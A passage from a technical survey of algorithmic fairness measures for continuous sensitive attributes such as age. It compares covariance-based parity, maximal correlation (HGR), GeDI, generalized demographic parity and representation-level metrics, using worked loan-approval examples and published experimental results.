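The size of the violation depends on where the scale starts, because the average score is in the denominator. Suppose equal numbers of people aged 20, 40 and 60 apply for a loan, and the bank approves 20, 30 and 40 per cent of each group. The covariance between age and approval is 1.33, the average age is 40 and the overall approval rate is 0.3, so the violation is 0.11. If the analyst counts age from 18, when people can first take out a loan, the average falls to 22 and the violation rises to 0.20.

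| Score | Average score | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 40 | 0.11 |
| Age in months | 480 | 0.11 |
| Years since turning 18 | 22 | 0.20 |
| Years until turning 65 | 25 | 0.18 |
| Years since turning 38 | 2 | 2.22 |

The bank's decisions are the same in every row, and it fails in every row because moving the starting point or changing the units cannot turn a non-zero covariance into zero. Nonlinear changes of scale can change the result. The bank that approved 40, 80 and 40 per cent of people aged 30, 50 and 70 passes if the score is age. If the score is the logarithm of age, it fails by a small margin in favour of older people, and if the score is age squared, it fails in favour of younger people.

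The choice of starting point matters most in training. When a penalty combines several columns, counting age from 18 almost doubles its violation, so training puts more weight on reducing differences by age relative to differences by sex or race. Three of the four datasets that Buyl and colleagues used include age as a sensitive attribute, but their description of the data doesn't state its starting point or scaling. They also report the largest violation across all columns, so the scaling could affect which attribute their results reflect.

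Dividing by something other than the average avoids the problem. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, propose a family of measures whose simplest member is

|cov(S, D)| / var(S)

Here var(S) is the variance of the score, the average squared distance from its mean. The result is the slope of the straight line that best fits approval against the score. In the example the slope is 0.005, so the approval rate rises by half a percentage point for each year of age. Measuring age in years since 18 leaves the slope unchanged, while measuring it in decades gives 5 percentage points per decade, which is the same rate in different units. For a score that is always 0 or 1, the slope equals the gap between the two groups' approval rates.

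Correlation depends on neither the starting point nor the units, and it is 0.18 in the example (or −0.18 for years until turning 65). Giuliani and colleagues consider this a drawback in some applications, because the scale of the outcome doesn't affect correlation either. Suppose an employer's salaries rise in a straight line with age, from £20,000 to £60,000. If the employer narrows the range to £38,000–£42,000, the slope and the difference between the youngest and oldest staff both fall by nine tenths, but the correlation between age and salary is still 1.

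Ferrara and colleagues want a measure to meet three stricter requirements. It should lie between 0 and 1, stay the same when the attribute is reversed, and not change under any rescaling that preserves people's order. Their comparison of pairs meets all three because it uses only the order. The violation of the weighted parity rule meets none of them. It can exceed 1, as the last row of the table shows, and in the earlier example with four loan applicants it differed between the group and its complement. However, a measure that uses only the order treats an age difference of one year the same as a difference of forty. For an attribute with meaningful units, such as age, the slope is probably the most useful figure to report.

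### When everyone has the same score

If everyone has the same score s, it cancels out:

E[s g₀] / E[s g₁] = E[g₀] / E[g₁]

Any classifier therefore passes, as long as s is not zero. Buyl and colleagues think a fairness rule should have this property, because an attribute that conveys no information about anyone cannot be grounds for discrimination. This is right for a measured quantity such as age. If every applicant is 40, the bank cannot be treating older applicants worse than younger ones.

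The weighted parity rule is always satisfied when everyone has the same score, which is wrong when the score is a proxy for group membership. Suppose a bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants and approves 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. An auditor who does not know anyone's sex gives each applicant a probability of 0.5 of being a woman. These probabilities are calibrated, since half the applicants are women, but they cannot be used to tell women from men. The weighted approval rate for women is 50 per cent, the same as the overall rate, so the bank passes with a violation of zero. The applicants differ in sex, and their scores are the same only because the auditor has no information about it. A bank that wanted to pass an audit would therefore have a reason to choose a bad proxy.

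A proxy that is only slightly informative is not much better. Suppose it gives half the applicants a calibrated probability of 0.6 of being a woman, and the other half 0.4. If the bank's decisions depend on sex but not on anything else the proxy picks up, the weighted rate for women is 49.6 per cent, which is 0.4 percentage points below the overall rate. Women's true rate is 10 points below it.

Assigning everyone to their more likely group can also mislead. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) shows that when an auditor measures disparity with a proxy model's predictions, the error is proportional to both the true disparity and the proxy model's error rates, so the measurement is least reliable when the true disparity is largest.

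A stricter rule would not fix this, because the problem comes from the scores. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives an example with two equal-sized groups and a single feature X between 0 and 1. In the first group, 80 per cent of people have an X below 0.5 and the rest are above 0.75. In the second group, 60 per cent are between 0.5 and 0.75 and the rest are above 0.75. The best guess from X is therefore that people below 0.5 belong to the first group and everyone else to the second.

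The example then adds 0.3 to X for people below 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 for everyone else, and uses the result as the prediction. Predictions have the same distribution in both guessed groups, so they are independent of the guess. But 40 per cent of the actual first group and 60 per cent of the actual second group have predictions in the lower half of the range. The guess puts the first group's members above 0.75 in the wrong group, and their predictions all fall in the upper half.

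Labels that an organisation has scrambled deliberately are safer, because chance alone determines the errors. If the procedure reports the truth three times in four, the covariance between the reported label and the decision is, on average, half the covariance for the true label. One is zero only if the other is, so passing in a large sample is evidence of parity between the true groups. If the procedure reports the truth half the time, the labels contain no information, so everyone has the same probability of membership and every classifier passes.

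For stated identity, whether a pass is informative depends on why the answers are the same. If all applicants actually identify with a group to the same degree, there is no difference for the bank to act on. But if everyone chose 3 out of 6 out of a habit of picking midpoints, a risk Pao and Uchikoshi raised, a pass would be as uninformative as one based on a useless proxy.

| | Measured quantity | Inferred probability | Stated identity | Scrambled label |
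|---|---|---|---|---|
| If all scores are 0 or 1, the rule compares | people with the two values | the guessed groups | the groups people name | the reported groups |
| Is it right that a constant score passes? | Yes | No | Yes, if the answers are accurate | No |
| A pass for approvals rules out | a straight-line trend with the quantity | a straight-line trend with the probability, but not a gap between the true groups | a straight-line trend with identification | a gap between the true groups, unless the labels are pure noise |
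| Can the rule miss bad treatment of people in the middle? | Yes | Yes, but they are a mixture of members and non-members | Yes, and they may include non-binary people | No, because there are only two scores |
| Does the size of a violation depend on where the scale starts? | Yes | No, because 0 and 1 have fixed meanings | Yes, if the endpoints are a convention | No, because 0 and 1 have fixed meanings |
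| Score for belonging to two groups at once | None without a cut-off | The probability of belonging to both | A choice, such as the product or the smaller score | The probability of belonging to both, given the reports |

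## How can dependence on a continuous attribute be measured when it is not a straight line?

The weighted parity rule passes a bank that approves 60, 30 and 60 per cent of people with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, because covariance detects only a straight-line trend. If an analyst instead labels the three groups 0, 1 and 0, to mark the people in the middle, the correlation with approval becomes −0.28. The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation (HGR), also known as maximal correlation, is the largest correlation across every relabelling.

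### The largest correlation after any transformation

HGR allows transformations of both the sensitive attribute and the decision:

HGR(S, D) = the largest possible value of corr(f(S), g(D))

Here f and g can be any functions whose results have a finite, non-zero variance. HGR lies between 0 and 1. *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues, 2019) recommends it as a fairness measure because it is zero only if the two variables are independent. If the approval rate differed at some ages, a function f that marked those ages would correlate with approval, so HGR could not be zero. A bank that approved everyone aged 40 to 60 and nobody else would have an HGR of 1.

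For a yes-or-no decision, g can only rename the two outcomes, which doesn't affect the size of the correlation. The best f replaces each score with the approval rate at that score. This gives

HGR² = var(approval rate at each score) / var(D)

If the groups are of equal size, the rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.02, and the decisions have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. HGR² is therefore 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08, which means the score accounts for 8 per cent of the variance in the bank's decisions. HGR is 0.28, so relabelling the groups 0, 1 and 0 was already the best choice. Baharlouei and colleagues prove an equivalent formula for any attribute with a finite number of values.

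HGR gives little weight to small groups. If the people in the middle made up 2 per cent of applicants instead of a third, HGR would fall to 0.09, even though the bank would still approve them half as often as everybody else. Only an HGR of exactly zero rules out any difference in approval rates, so a small group can face a large difference even when HGR is near zero.

### From a table of frequencies to a training penalty

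When the attribute or the prediction takes many values, no computer can try every function. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, avoided the search by using a theorem that Witsenhausen published in 1975. Imagine a table with a row for each value of the attribute and a column for each value of the prediction. Each cell contains the share of people with that combination, divided by the square root of the row's share times the column's share:

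P(s, d) / √(P(s) P(d))

The singular values of a table measure the strengths of the separate patterns that add up to it. In this table the largest is always 1 and reflects only the sizes of the rows and columns. Witsenhausen proved that the second largest equals HGR.

The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared cells. Subtracting 1 for the largest leaves the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far the frequencies are from independence:

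χ² = Σ P(s, d)² / (P(s) P(d)) − 1

χ² is the sum of HGR² and the squared correlations of any weaker patterns, so HGR² can't exceed χ², and a model with a χ² of zero also has an HGR of zero. For a yes-or-no decision, the table has only two columns and at most two non-zero singular values, so HGR² and χ² are equal (both are 0.08 in the example). With more columns, the bound can be loose. For example, if a lender charges each of ten age groups a different interest rate, HGR is 1 and χ² is 9.

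Mary and colleagues use this upper bound as a training penalty. For continuous variables, their method estimates the joint density, which describes how common each combination of values is, by placing a smooth Gaussian bump at each person's pair of values and adding up the bumps. It then calculates χ² from this estimate. The penalty changes gradually with the predictions and works on small batches of data, as deep neural networks require. In their experiments, the method compared favourably with existing methods for binary attributes and could also protect continuous attributes.

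For equalised odds, an analyst can calculate HGR separately for people who would repay and people who would default. At the bank with 100 male and 100 female applicants, the HGR between sex and approval is 0 among those who would repay and 0.20 among those who would default. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2020) also derives penalties from maximal correlation for both demographic parity and equalised odds. If the true outcome is continuous, such as the amount a borrower repays, there may be only one person at each value, so the estimate depends even more on smoothing.

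### The adversarial estimate

*Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2019) studies regression models, which predict a number instead of a category, and proposes two penalties. One keeps the chi-squared bound but estimates it with a neural network. The other searches for f and g directly by training one network to transform the sensitive attribute and another to transform the prediction, so that the correlation between their outputs is as large as possible.

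The prediction model is instead trained to lower the estimated HGR, which serves as its unfairness penalty. After each update to the prediction model, the networks for f and g are trained again to detect any remaining dependence. Across a whole population, no pair of functions can give a correlation above HGR, so this method approaches the true value from below, whereas the chi-squared bound lies above it.

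In finite samples the errors can go the other way. *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) tested both estimators on artificial data made by adding noise to known relationships, so the best transformations were known. The density method often gave values that were too low. An exact upper bound cannot be too low, so the likely cause is error in the estimated density. For points arranged in a circle, the neural networks gave values that were too high because they had fitted the noise. The transformations they learned gave much weaker correlations on new points from the same circle.

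### Noise, spread and missing detail

Giuliani and colleagues point out that overfitting is a general problem with HGR. If everyone has a different income, f can map each income to the decision that person received, so the correlation is 1 even if the bank decided by tossing coins.

Less extreme cases are also misleading. Suppose 1,000 people of 51 different ages apply, and the bank's decisions have nothing to do with age. Approval rates will still differ between ages by chance, and the average HGR² calculated from such samples is (51 − 1)/(1,000 − 1), or about 0.05. This gives an HGR of 0.22, not far below the 0.28 of the bank that was half as likely to approve people in the middle of the age range. With 10,000 applicants, the HGR would be 0.07. An auditor should therefore compare an estimate with what chance alone would produce, for example by shuffling the ages among the applicants and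 calculating HGR again.

Smoothing the density or limiting the size of a neural network reduces overfitting, but Giuliani and colleagues object that users can't easily tell how these choices affect the result. The network method also depends on random starting values. When Giuliani and Lombardi ran it with 30 random seeds, the estimates fluctuated strongly, so a bank and its regulator could get different results from the same records.

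In *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) prefer a measure based on conditional averages and call HGR computationally intractable because it requires a search over functions. Their objection applies to continuous predictions, but not to yes-or-no decisions about people whose scores take a limited number of values, for which the formula above is exact.

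A single HGR value also doesn't show which ages or incomes are at a disadvantage. For yes-or-no decisions, an analyst can plot the approval rate at each age, which is the best f. For numerical predictions, g also transforms the prediction, so f may not show who receives low predictions. The density method doesn't produce f or g, while the neural networks produce versions of both that an analyst can plot but that have no simple formula.

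Giuliani and colleagues also question whether every dependence is unfair. Suppose a bank's model gives every 30-year-old applicant a 0.5 probability of repaying, while half of the 70-year-olds get 0.2 and the other half get 0.8. The averages are equal, but HGR is 1 because the distance of a prediction from 0.5 reveals the applicant's age. Giuliani and colleagues argue that in some settings only the average should matter, since a legitimate factor related to age might explain the wider spread. Whether this is right depends on how the bank uses the predictions. If it approves everyone above 0.6, it approves half of the 70-year-olds and none of the 30-year-olds, so the high HGR reflects a real difference in treatment.

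### Generalized Disparate Impact

The slope of approval against the score belongs to a family of measures that Giuliani and colleagues call Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI). The larger members fit a curve. With powers up to k, an analyst finds the best fit of the form

prediction ≈ constant + a₁S + a₂S² + … + a_kS^k

and GeDI is |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_k|. The predictions themselves stay untransformed, so the measure responds only to changes in their average and, unlike HGR, falls if the bank narrows the differences between people. The user chooses k, or chooses other functions of S in place of powers.

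With k = 1, GeDI is zero for the approval rates of 60, 30 and 60 per cent. With k = 2, the curve 0.6 − 1.2S + 1.2S² passes through all three rates, so GeDI is 2.4. However, k = 2 is not enough for every pattern. If four equal groups with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have approval rates of 40, 80, 20 and 60 per cent, there is no linear or quadratic trend, so GeDI is zero until k reaches 3.

GeDI is zero exactly when each power of S up to k has zero covariance with the prediction. For approvals, this is the same as applying the weighted parity rule to columns for age, age squared and so on. Software built for that rule can therefore also detect curved patterns.

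The size of GeDI is harder to interpret once k exceeds 1. If the three scores are −0.5, 0 and 0.5 instead of 0, 0.5 and 1, the same approval rates follow the curve 0.3 + 1.2S², and GeDI falls from 2.4 to 1.2. Shifting the scores in this way does not change the slope. An analyst who reports GeDI for a curve should also report the scale, or plot the curve.

GeDI also lets an analyst set a separate limit for each power. A company could allow predicted salaries to rise steadily with age but forbid any curve, such as a drop for people in their fifties, so that the remaining dependence is a single slope.

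Giuliani and colleagues tested constraints with k = 5 on two datasets. The Communities & Crimes data describe US communities, and the task was to predict violent crime, with the percentage of Black residents as the sensitive attribute. The Adult data were used to predict income, with age as the sensitive attribute. Without constraints, the predictions depended on the sensitive attribute about twice as strongly as the original outcomes did for crime, and about four times as strongly for income. The constraints set a limit of 0.2 times the dependence in the original outcomes.

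For crime, a constrained random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) reached 0.24 on the training data but 0.69 on new data. The share of variance it explained in new data fell from 63 to 46 per cent. For income, a penalty reduced a neural network's figure on new data from 4.12 to 0.91, and its accuracy stayed at 83 per cent. When the attribute was continuous, none of the constrained models met the limit on new data. Models constrained for a binary attribute, with k = 1, usually came much closer to it, so a fifth-degree curve probably still allows much overfitting.

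### HGR with polynomials

Giuliani and Lombardi applied the same restriction to HGR by requiring f and g to be polynomials of chosen degrees. Raising a degree never lowers the result, so a user can raise it until the gain becomes negligible. On three benchmark datasets, this happened at around degree 3. The method gives the same answer every time, and the coefficients show which powers matter.

On the artificial data, polynomials of degree 5 came close to the correct correlation in every case except a rapidly oscillating curve, y = sin(x²), which probably needed a higher degree. A faster version transforms only one variable at a time, tries both directions and keeps the larger result. It needs only an ordinary least-squares fit, which was almost a hundred times faster than using a general optimiser for the same calculation. It fails on the circle, where neither variable is a function of the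 other. For yes-or-no decisions, it gives the same result as the full version, because transforming them does not change the correlation.

Giuliani and Lombardi then trained neural networks with three penalties, each with an upper limit on HGR. The sensitive attribute and target were income and child poverty in the Census data, the percentage of white residents and violent crime in Communities & Crimes, and age and income in Adult. The table gives results on new data. The score is the share of variance explained (R²) for the first two datasets. For Adult it is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner.

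| Data and limit | Penalty | Score | HGR, measured by the penalty's own method | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 0.4 | None | 0.69 | – | 32 s |
| | Two polynomials | 0.20 | 0.36 | 70 s |
| | One polynomial | 0.22 | 0.36 | 38 s |
| | Neural networks | 0.19 | 0.35 | 88 s |
| Communities & Crimes, 0.3 | None | 0.52 | – | 6 s |
| | Two polynomials | 0.27 | 0.37 | 39 s |
| | One polynomial | 0.27 | 0.36 | 12 s |
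| | Neural networks | 0.28 | 0.46 | 60 s |
| Adult, 0.2 | None | 0.91 | – | 15 s |
| | Two polynomials | 0.88 | 0.19 | 57 s |
| | One polynomial | 0.87 | 0.20 | 22 s |
| | Neural networks | 0.88 | 0.20 | 73 s |

The penalties reduce predictive power by about the same amount, so the main advantages of the polynomials are speed and repeatability. All three penalties exceeded the limit on new data for Communities & Crimes, and the neural networks exceeded it most. The large drop in predictive power on the Census data is unsurprising, because child poverty is closely tied to income and a model can't predict it well without using income.

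HGR and GeDI have different purposes, but *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations for Fair and Robust Machine Learning* (Giuliani, 2025) shows that in a common framework they differ only by a scaling factor that depends on the data. In the simplest case, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the prediction's standard deviation to the attribute's.

### Comparing pairs of people

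Some measures avoid the search for f and g by comparing pairs of people. Distance covariance is positive if people who are far apart in the sensitive attribute also tend to be far apart in treatment. For the three groups with approval rates of 60, 30 and 60 per cent, the average product of the two distances is 0.227, compared with 0.222 if score and approval were independent. Distance correlation, which rescales distance covariance to lie between 0 and 1, is 0.16 for these groups.

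The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) replaces distances with similarities, which the user defines through a function called a kernel. Distance covariance is zero only when the variables are independent, provided they have finite averages, but whether this holds for HSIC depends on the kernel. If the kernel multiplies two people's values, HSIC is the squared covariance and misses the middle group. Baharlouei and colleagues object that more flexible kernels can require too much computation, and that HSIC has no fixed scale, so its values are hard to interpret. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, reaching about half a million for 1,000 people.

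There is little evidence on which of these measures works best for a continuous attribute. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare HSIC and other kernel measures with their own and report that theirs balances fairness and accuracy better, but they consider only binary sensitive attributes.

### Removing the attribute from the data

In *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026) remove information about the sensitive attribute from the data before training the model, rather than penalising a measure of dependence. An earlier version of this approach, null-space projection, worked with straight-line relationships and categorical attributes.

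Suppose a regression predicts age, measured from its average, as 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings, with both features standardized. Someone with an income of 1 and savings of 2 has a predicted age of 2.2. The projection subtracts 2.2 × 0.6 from their income and 2.2 × 0.8 from their savings, leaving −0.32 and 0.24. The same regression now predicts 0 for everyone. Another regression may still be able to predict age from the changed features, so the method fits a new one and projects again.

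A kernel extends the method to curved relationships by representing the data as a table of similarities between people. This table is equivalent to a list of new features that include non-linear combinations of the old ones. Störck and colleagues show how to remove the predictive direction by changing the table, without writing out the features. The result is still a valid table of similarities, so any method that uses such a table can learn from it. The same changes can be applied to people who were not in the training data.

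Each round removes only the direction that one regression has found. The final predictions may still depend on age, so an analyst still has to measure that dependence. More rounds generally make the predictions fairer but less accurate.

Störck and colleagues tested the method on Communities & Crimes and on survey data from Montana, where they predicted incomes and commuting times with age as the sensitive attribute. They compared it with a neural network using the penalty of Mary and colleagues and a regression using HSIC. For crime, these two existing methods achieved lower HGR when the fairness requirement was strong. For income, support vector regression (a standard kernel method) trained on the altered table generally gave the best trade-off. For commuting times, most methods predicted no better than giving everyone the average, but the new method predicted better than that and also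 made the predictions considerably fairer.

In a further test on the income data, removing only straight-line information eventually stopped improving fairness, and errors kept growing even after 200 rounds. The kernel version continued to become fairer. Its main limitation is that the computing time for each round grows with the cube of the number of people. An approximation avoids the slowest step with little effect on the results, but it still needs a table with an entry for every pair of people.

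| Method | What zero means | What the data allow | What an analyst can read off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (GeDI with k = 1) | No straight-line trend | A simple and stable estimate | Change in the average prediction per unit of the attribute |
| GeDI with k above 1 | No trend in the average that powers up to k can detect | A quick estimate, but a large k can overfit | The fitted curve; the total depends on the scale |
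| HGR from approval rates | Independence | An exact calculation for yes-or-no decisions, reliable only with many people at each score | Share of variance explained and the approval rate at each score |
| HGR bound from a density | Independence, if the density is correct | The same result each time, but sometimes too low | Overall strength only |
| HGR from neural networks | No dependence that the networks could find | A flexible estimate that varies between runs and can overfit | Overall strength and plots of f and g |
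| HGR from polynomials | No dependence that the chosen degrees can detect | The same result each time, but too low if the degrees are too small | Overall strength, plots and coefficients |
| Distance covariance and HSIC | Independence, for HSIC only with a suitable kernel | A direct calculation from pairs, expensive for large datasets | Overall strength only |
| Null-space projection | The regression just removed no longer predicts the attribute | Removal of curved patterns, mainly in small datasets | No measure of fairness, so the predictions need a separate test |

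## How can treatment be compared at every value of a continuous attribute?

An auditor can plot a bank's approval rate at each age and draw a horizontal line at the overall rate. If age makes no difference to approval, the curve lies on the line. Several fairness measures summarise how far the curve is from the line.

### The average distance from the overall rate

*Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* proposes the average distance between the curve and the line:

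GDP = E[ |m(S) − m| ]

Here m(s) is the average decision or prediction for people with the value s, and m is the average for everybody. The bank that approves 60, 30 and 60 per cent of three equal groups has an overall rate of 50 per cent, so the distances from m are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The Generalized Demographic Parity (GDP) is their average, 0.133. The bank passes the weighted parity rule, but its GDP is above zero because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out.

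With only two groups, GDP equals 2p(1 − p) times the gap between their approval rates, where p is one group's share of the population. For the bank that approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, GDP is 0.1, half the gap of 0.2. Like HGR, GDP gives little weight to small groups. If the people in the middle made up 2 per cent of applicants and the bank still approved them half as often as everybody else, GDP would be only 0.012.

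Counting age from 18 or converting it from years to months doesn't change generalized demographic parity (GDP), because the same people still share each value. GDP also ignores the order of the values, so an auditor needs the plot to see whether older or younger people fare worse.

### Estimating the rate at one age

If a bank records ages to the day, there may be only one applicant of any given age, and an approval rate based on one person is meaningless. The rate at each age has to be estimated using data on applicants of similar ages.

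One way to estimate the rate at each age is to divide the scale into bins of equal width and use the average in each bin. The other is to use a kernel, a function that gives people less weight the further they are from the age in question. For the rate at 40, a 40-year-old might count fully, people aged 35 and 45 might count half, and people under 30 or over 50 not at all. Each weight is in effect a membership score for the group "around 40", which Jiang and colleagues call a soft group, and the estimate is the rate weighted by these scores.

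Suppose the approval rate rises by one percentage point per year of age, and applicants are spread evenly across ages. Averaging over a bin from 40 to 50 gives an estimate for 40-year-olds that is 5 points too high, because it equals the rate for 45-year-olds. A kernel centred on 40 gives the right rate because the lower rates of slightly younger people offset the higher rates of slightly older ones.

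This cancellation explains the error rates that Jiang and colleagues derive. Let N be the number of people and h the width of the bins or kernel. In both methods, narrowing h leaves fewer people in each average, so the squared error due to chance is proportional to 1/(Nh). The squared error due to mixing different ages is proportional to h² for bins but only h⁴ for a symmetric kernel. The best balance gives

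- for bins, h proportional to N^(−1/3) and a squared error of order N^(−2/3)
- for kernels, h proportional to N^(−1/5) and a squared error of order N^(−4/5)

With 1,000 times as much data, the bound on the squared error falls by a factor of 100 for bins and about 250 for kernels. The kernel rate applies to smooth curves, without corners or jumps. The cancellation also fails at the ends of the scale, because the youngest applicants have no younger neighbours.

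Jiang and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated data whose true GDP they could calculate. The error of the bin estimate depended heavily on the bin width, while the kernel estimate was accurate over a wider range of widths and changed little with the shape of the kernel.

Neither method removes the effect of chance. If a bank decided 1,000 applications by tossing a coin, 50 age bands of 20 people each would give a GDP of about 0.09, and five bands of 200 would give about 0.025. As with HGR, an auditor can shuffle the ages to see what GDP chance alone would produce.

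Jiang and colleagues also used the kernel estimate as a training penalty. On the Adult data, with age as the sensitive attribute, and on Communities & Crime, with the percentage of Black residents, the penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and GDP than adversarial training or the HGR penalty of Mary and colleagues. Splitting the attribute into two groups made the results worse. On data from a Slovak social network, the penalty reduced GDP by at least 80 per cent and accuracy by about 2 per cent. These comparisons favour the method somewhat, because the same kernel estimate served as both the penalty and the final test.

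The paper also relates GDP to adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to guess the sensitive attribute from the predictions. The paper scales the attribute to run from 0 to 1, scores the second network by one minus its average error, and proves that the best possible score is at least GDP. But a network that always guesses 0.5 already scores at least 0.5, and GDP can't exceed 0.5, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training lowers GDP.

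### Variance instead of distance, for many attributes at once

Squaring the distances before averaging them gives the variance of the curve. For the three groups this is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3 = 0.02. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, call this measure DPVar:

DPVar = var( E[prediction | S] )

It is zero exactly when GDP is zero, but gives more weight to large departures from the average. For yes-or-no decisions, dividing it by the variance of the decisions gives the square of HGR.

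Squaring makes it possible to estimate the curve by ordinary regression, which matters when there are several sensitive attributes. A kernel needs people who are similar in every attribute, and such people become scarce as attributes are added. The released software for GDP also evaluates the curve at 18 values of each attribute. With ten attributes, that would be 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, combinations. Petrulionyte and colleagues calculate that storing them for one small batch of data would take 28.6 petabytes of memory.

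Their method trains a second neural network to predict the first model's output from the sensitive attributes alone. The conditional average m(s) minimizes the average squared error in this task, so the variance of the second network's outputs estimates DPVar. The network can learn patterns shared by different combinations of attributes and doesn't need many people with each combination.

Since m(s) changes whenever the main model changes, the second network must be updated throughout training. Petrulionyte and colleagues give two ways to adjust the main model. Functional bilevel optimization (FBO) uses an exact formula for the effect of a small change. If people with a given combination of attributes receive above-average predictions, the formula lowers their predictions in proportion to the excess. Iterative differentiation (ITD) traces how a change in the main model would alter the next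 few updates of the second network.

The first test used simulated data with two useful features. The sensitive attributes affected the average of one feature but only the spread of the other. A model with equal averages should drop the first feature and keep the second. FBO came close to the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range. ITD moved in the same direction but covered less of the range. Penalties based on straight-line trends failed, as the simulation was designed to show.

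The next test used 21 public datasets, each with 3 to 20 numerical columns treated as sensitive. The columns were not actually sensitive, but Petrulionyte and colleagues chose them because they helped to predict the outcome and because other columns contained similar information. They set three limits on DPVar and counted how often each method had the lowest prediction error within each limit. ITD did so most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the strictest and loosest limits, and was narrowly behind a version of the GDP penalty at the middle one. That version was at a disadvantage because it first compressed all the sensitive columns into two.

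Results on real demographic data were less clear. For Communities & Crime, the sensitive attributes were ten percentages describing each community's race, age, immigration and English proficiency. FBO and ITD were among the best methods over most of the range, but so was a version of HSIC that detects only linear trends. This version took 0.58 seconds to train, compared with 9.4 for FBO and 46.6 for ITD. Linear trends probably account for most of the dependence in these data, so analysts may want to try the linear penalty first.

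### Comparing whole distributions in a representation

Many neural networks have an encoder, which turns each applicant's data into a list of numbers called a representation, and a prediction head, which turns that list into a prediction. An organisation may reuse one encoder for many tasks, each with its own head, and would like every head to be fair without testing each one.

Average predictions can differ by age even when the representation has the same average at every age. Suppose the representation is a single number z, which is 0 for every 50-year-old and equally likely to be −1 or 1 for people aged 30 or 70. The average of z is 0 at every age, but a head that predicts 1 − z² gives every 50-year-old a prediction of 1 and everyone else 0. If the three age groups are equal in size, the GDP of this head is 0.44.

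*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* therefore compares the whole distribution of the representation at each value of S with its distribution for everybody. It uses an integral probability metric (IPM), which is the largest difference between two distributions in the average of any function from a chosen set V. In the example, the average of z² is 0 for 50-year-olds and 2/3 for everybody, so if z² is in V, the IPM at age 50 is at least 2/3. The expected integral probability metric, or EIPM, is the average over all values of S:

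EIPM = E[ IPM(distribution of z given S, distribution of z overall) ]

If a head belongs to V, its GDP can't exceed the EIPM, because the head is one of the functions that the IPM considers. For other heads, the paper proves that

GDP ≤ EIPM + 2κ

where κ bounds how far any permitted head can be from the nearest function in V. An organisation can therefore limit the GDP of many future heads by controlling one number.

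The guarantee is useful mainly for smooth heads. A head that approves everyone above a cut-off jumps from 0 to 1, and every continuous function differs from it by at least 0.5 somewhere near the jump. If V contains only continuous functions, 2κ is therefore at least 1 and the bound is uninformative. Only an EIPM of exactly zero, with a large enough V, would guarantee equal approval rates for every cut-off.

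To estimate the EIPM, the paper weights each person by how close their sensitive attribute is to the value in question, as in the kernel estimate of GDP. It uses a set V for which a formula gives the largest difference directly, a version known as maximum mean discrepancy. The estimate smooths only the sensitive attribute, so how fast its error falls doesn't depend on how many numbers the representation contains. In simulations with 100 people, the kernel estimate was clearly more accurate than estimates that divided the attribute into two, three or four bins, and adding bins increased their bias.

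The resulting training method, FREM, gave better trade-offs than penalties based on GDP or HGR on Adult and Communities & Crime, and performed about as well on social network data. Three methods that required a two-group attribute did worse, and on Adult they could not reduce GDP below a certain level no matter how strong the fairness requirement was. FREM handles only one continuous attribute at a time. The paper also treats a GDP of zero as proof that predictions are independent of the attribute, which is true for yes-or-no decisions but not for predicted probabilities.

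### How cut points hide and create gaps

Regulators and auditors often want named groups to report on, so they divide the scale. *Fair Enough?* (2023) discusses how a lender should do this under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids age discrimination. The lender could treat each year of age as a group, use bands with equal numbers of people, or use commonly recognised age groups.

The choice can determine the result. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants in each decade of age from the twenties to the seventies. It approves 30 per cent of people in their forties and fifties and 60 per cent of everyone else. An auditor who divides the applicants into two groups could report any of the following:

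| Age at which the auditor cuts | Approval rate below the cut | Approval rate from the cut upwards | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 45% | Older people are worse off |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | No difference |
| 60 | 45% | 60% | Younger people are worse off |

The cut at 50 hides the bad treatment of people in their forties and fifties. The cut at 40 shows that something is wrong, but wrongly suggests that people in their sixties and seventies are disadvantaged. Cutting at both 40 and 60 would give the auditor the correct rates of 60, 30 and 60 per cent.

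Using many narrow bands makes false alarms more likely. If a bank ignores age completely and an auditor tests 20 bands separately, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent.

Training a model to be fair across one cutoff can leave gaps in treatment at other cutoffs. *Fair Forests* (2017) trained decision trees on credit and health data, protecting age either as a number or as two groups. The tree that protected numerical age was fairer at every possible cutoff than the other tree was at the one cutoff it was trained on. For random forests, the two approaches performed equally well.

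For rankings, Ferrara and colleagues avoid bands by swapping people in adjacent positions, so each swap changes the order of only one pair. If the attribute is age, their algorithm makes swaps that reduce the imbalance between pairs with the older person on top and pairs with the younger person on top, until the imbalance is within a set limit. They prove that no other ranking within the limit reverses fewer pairs of the original order. On four real datasets, their algorithm gave better trade-offs than methods that first divided the attribute into groups.

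### Searching for the most unequal groups

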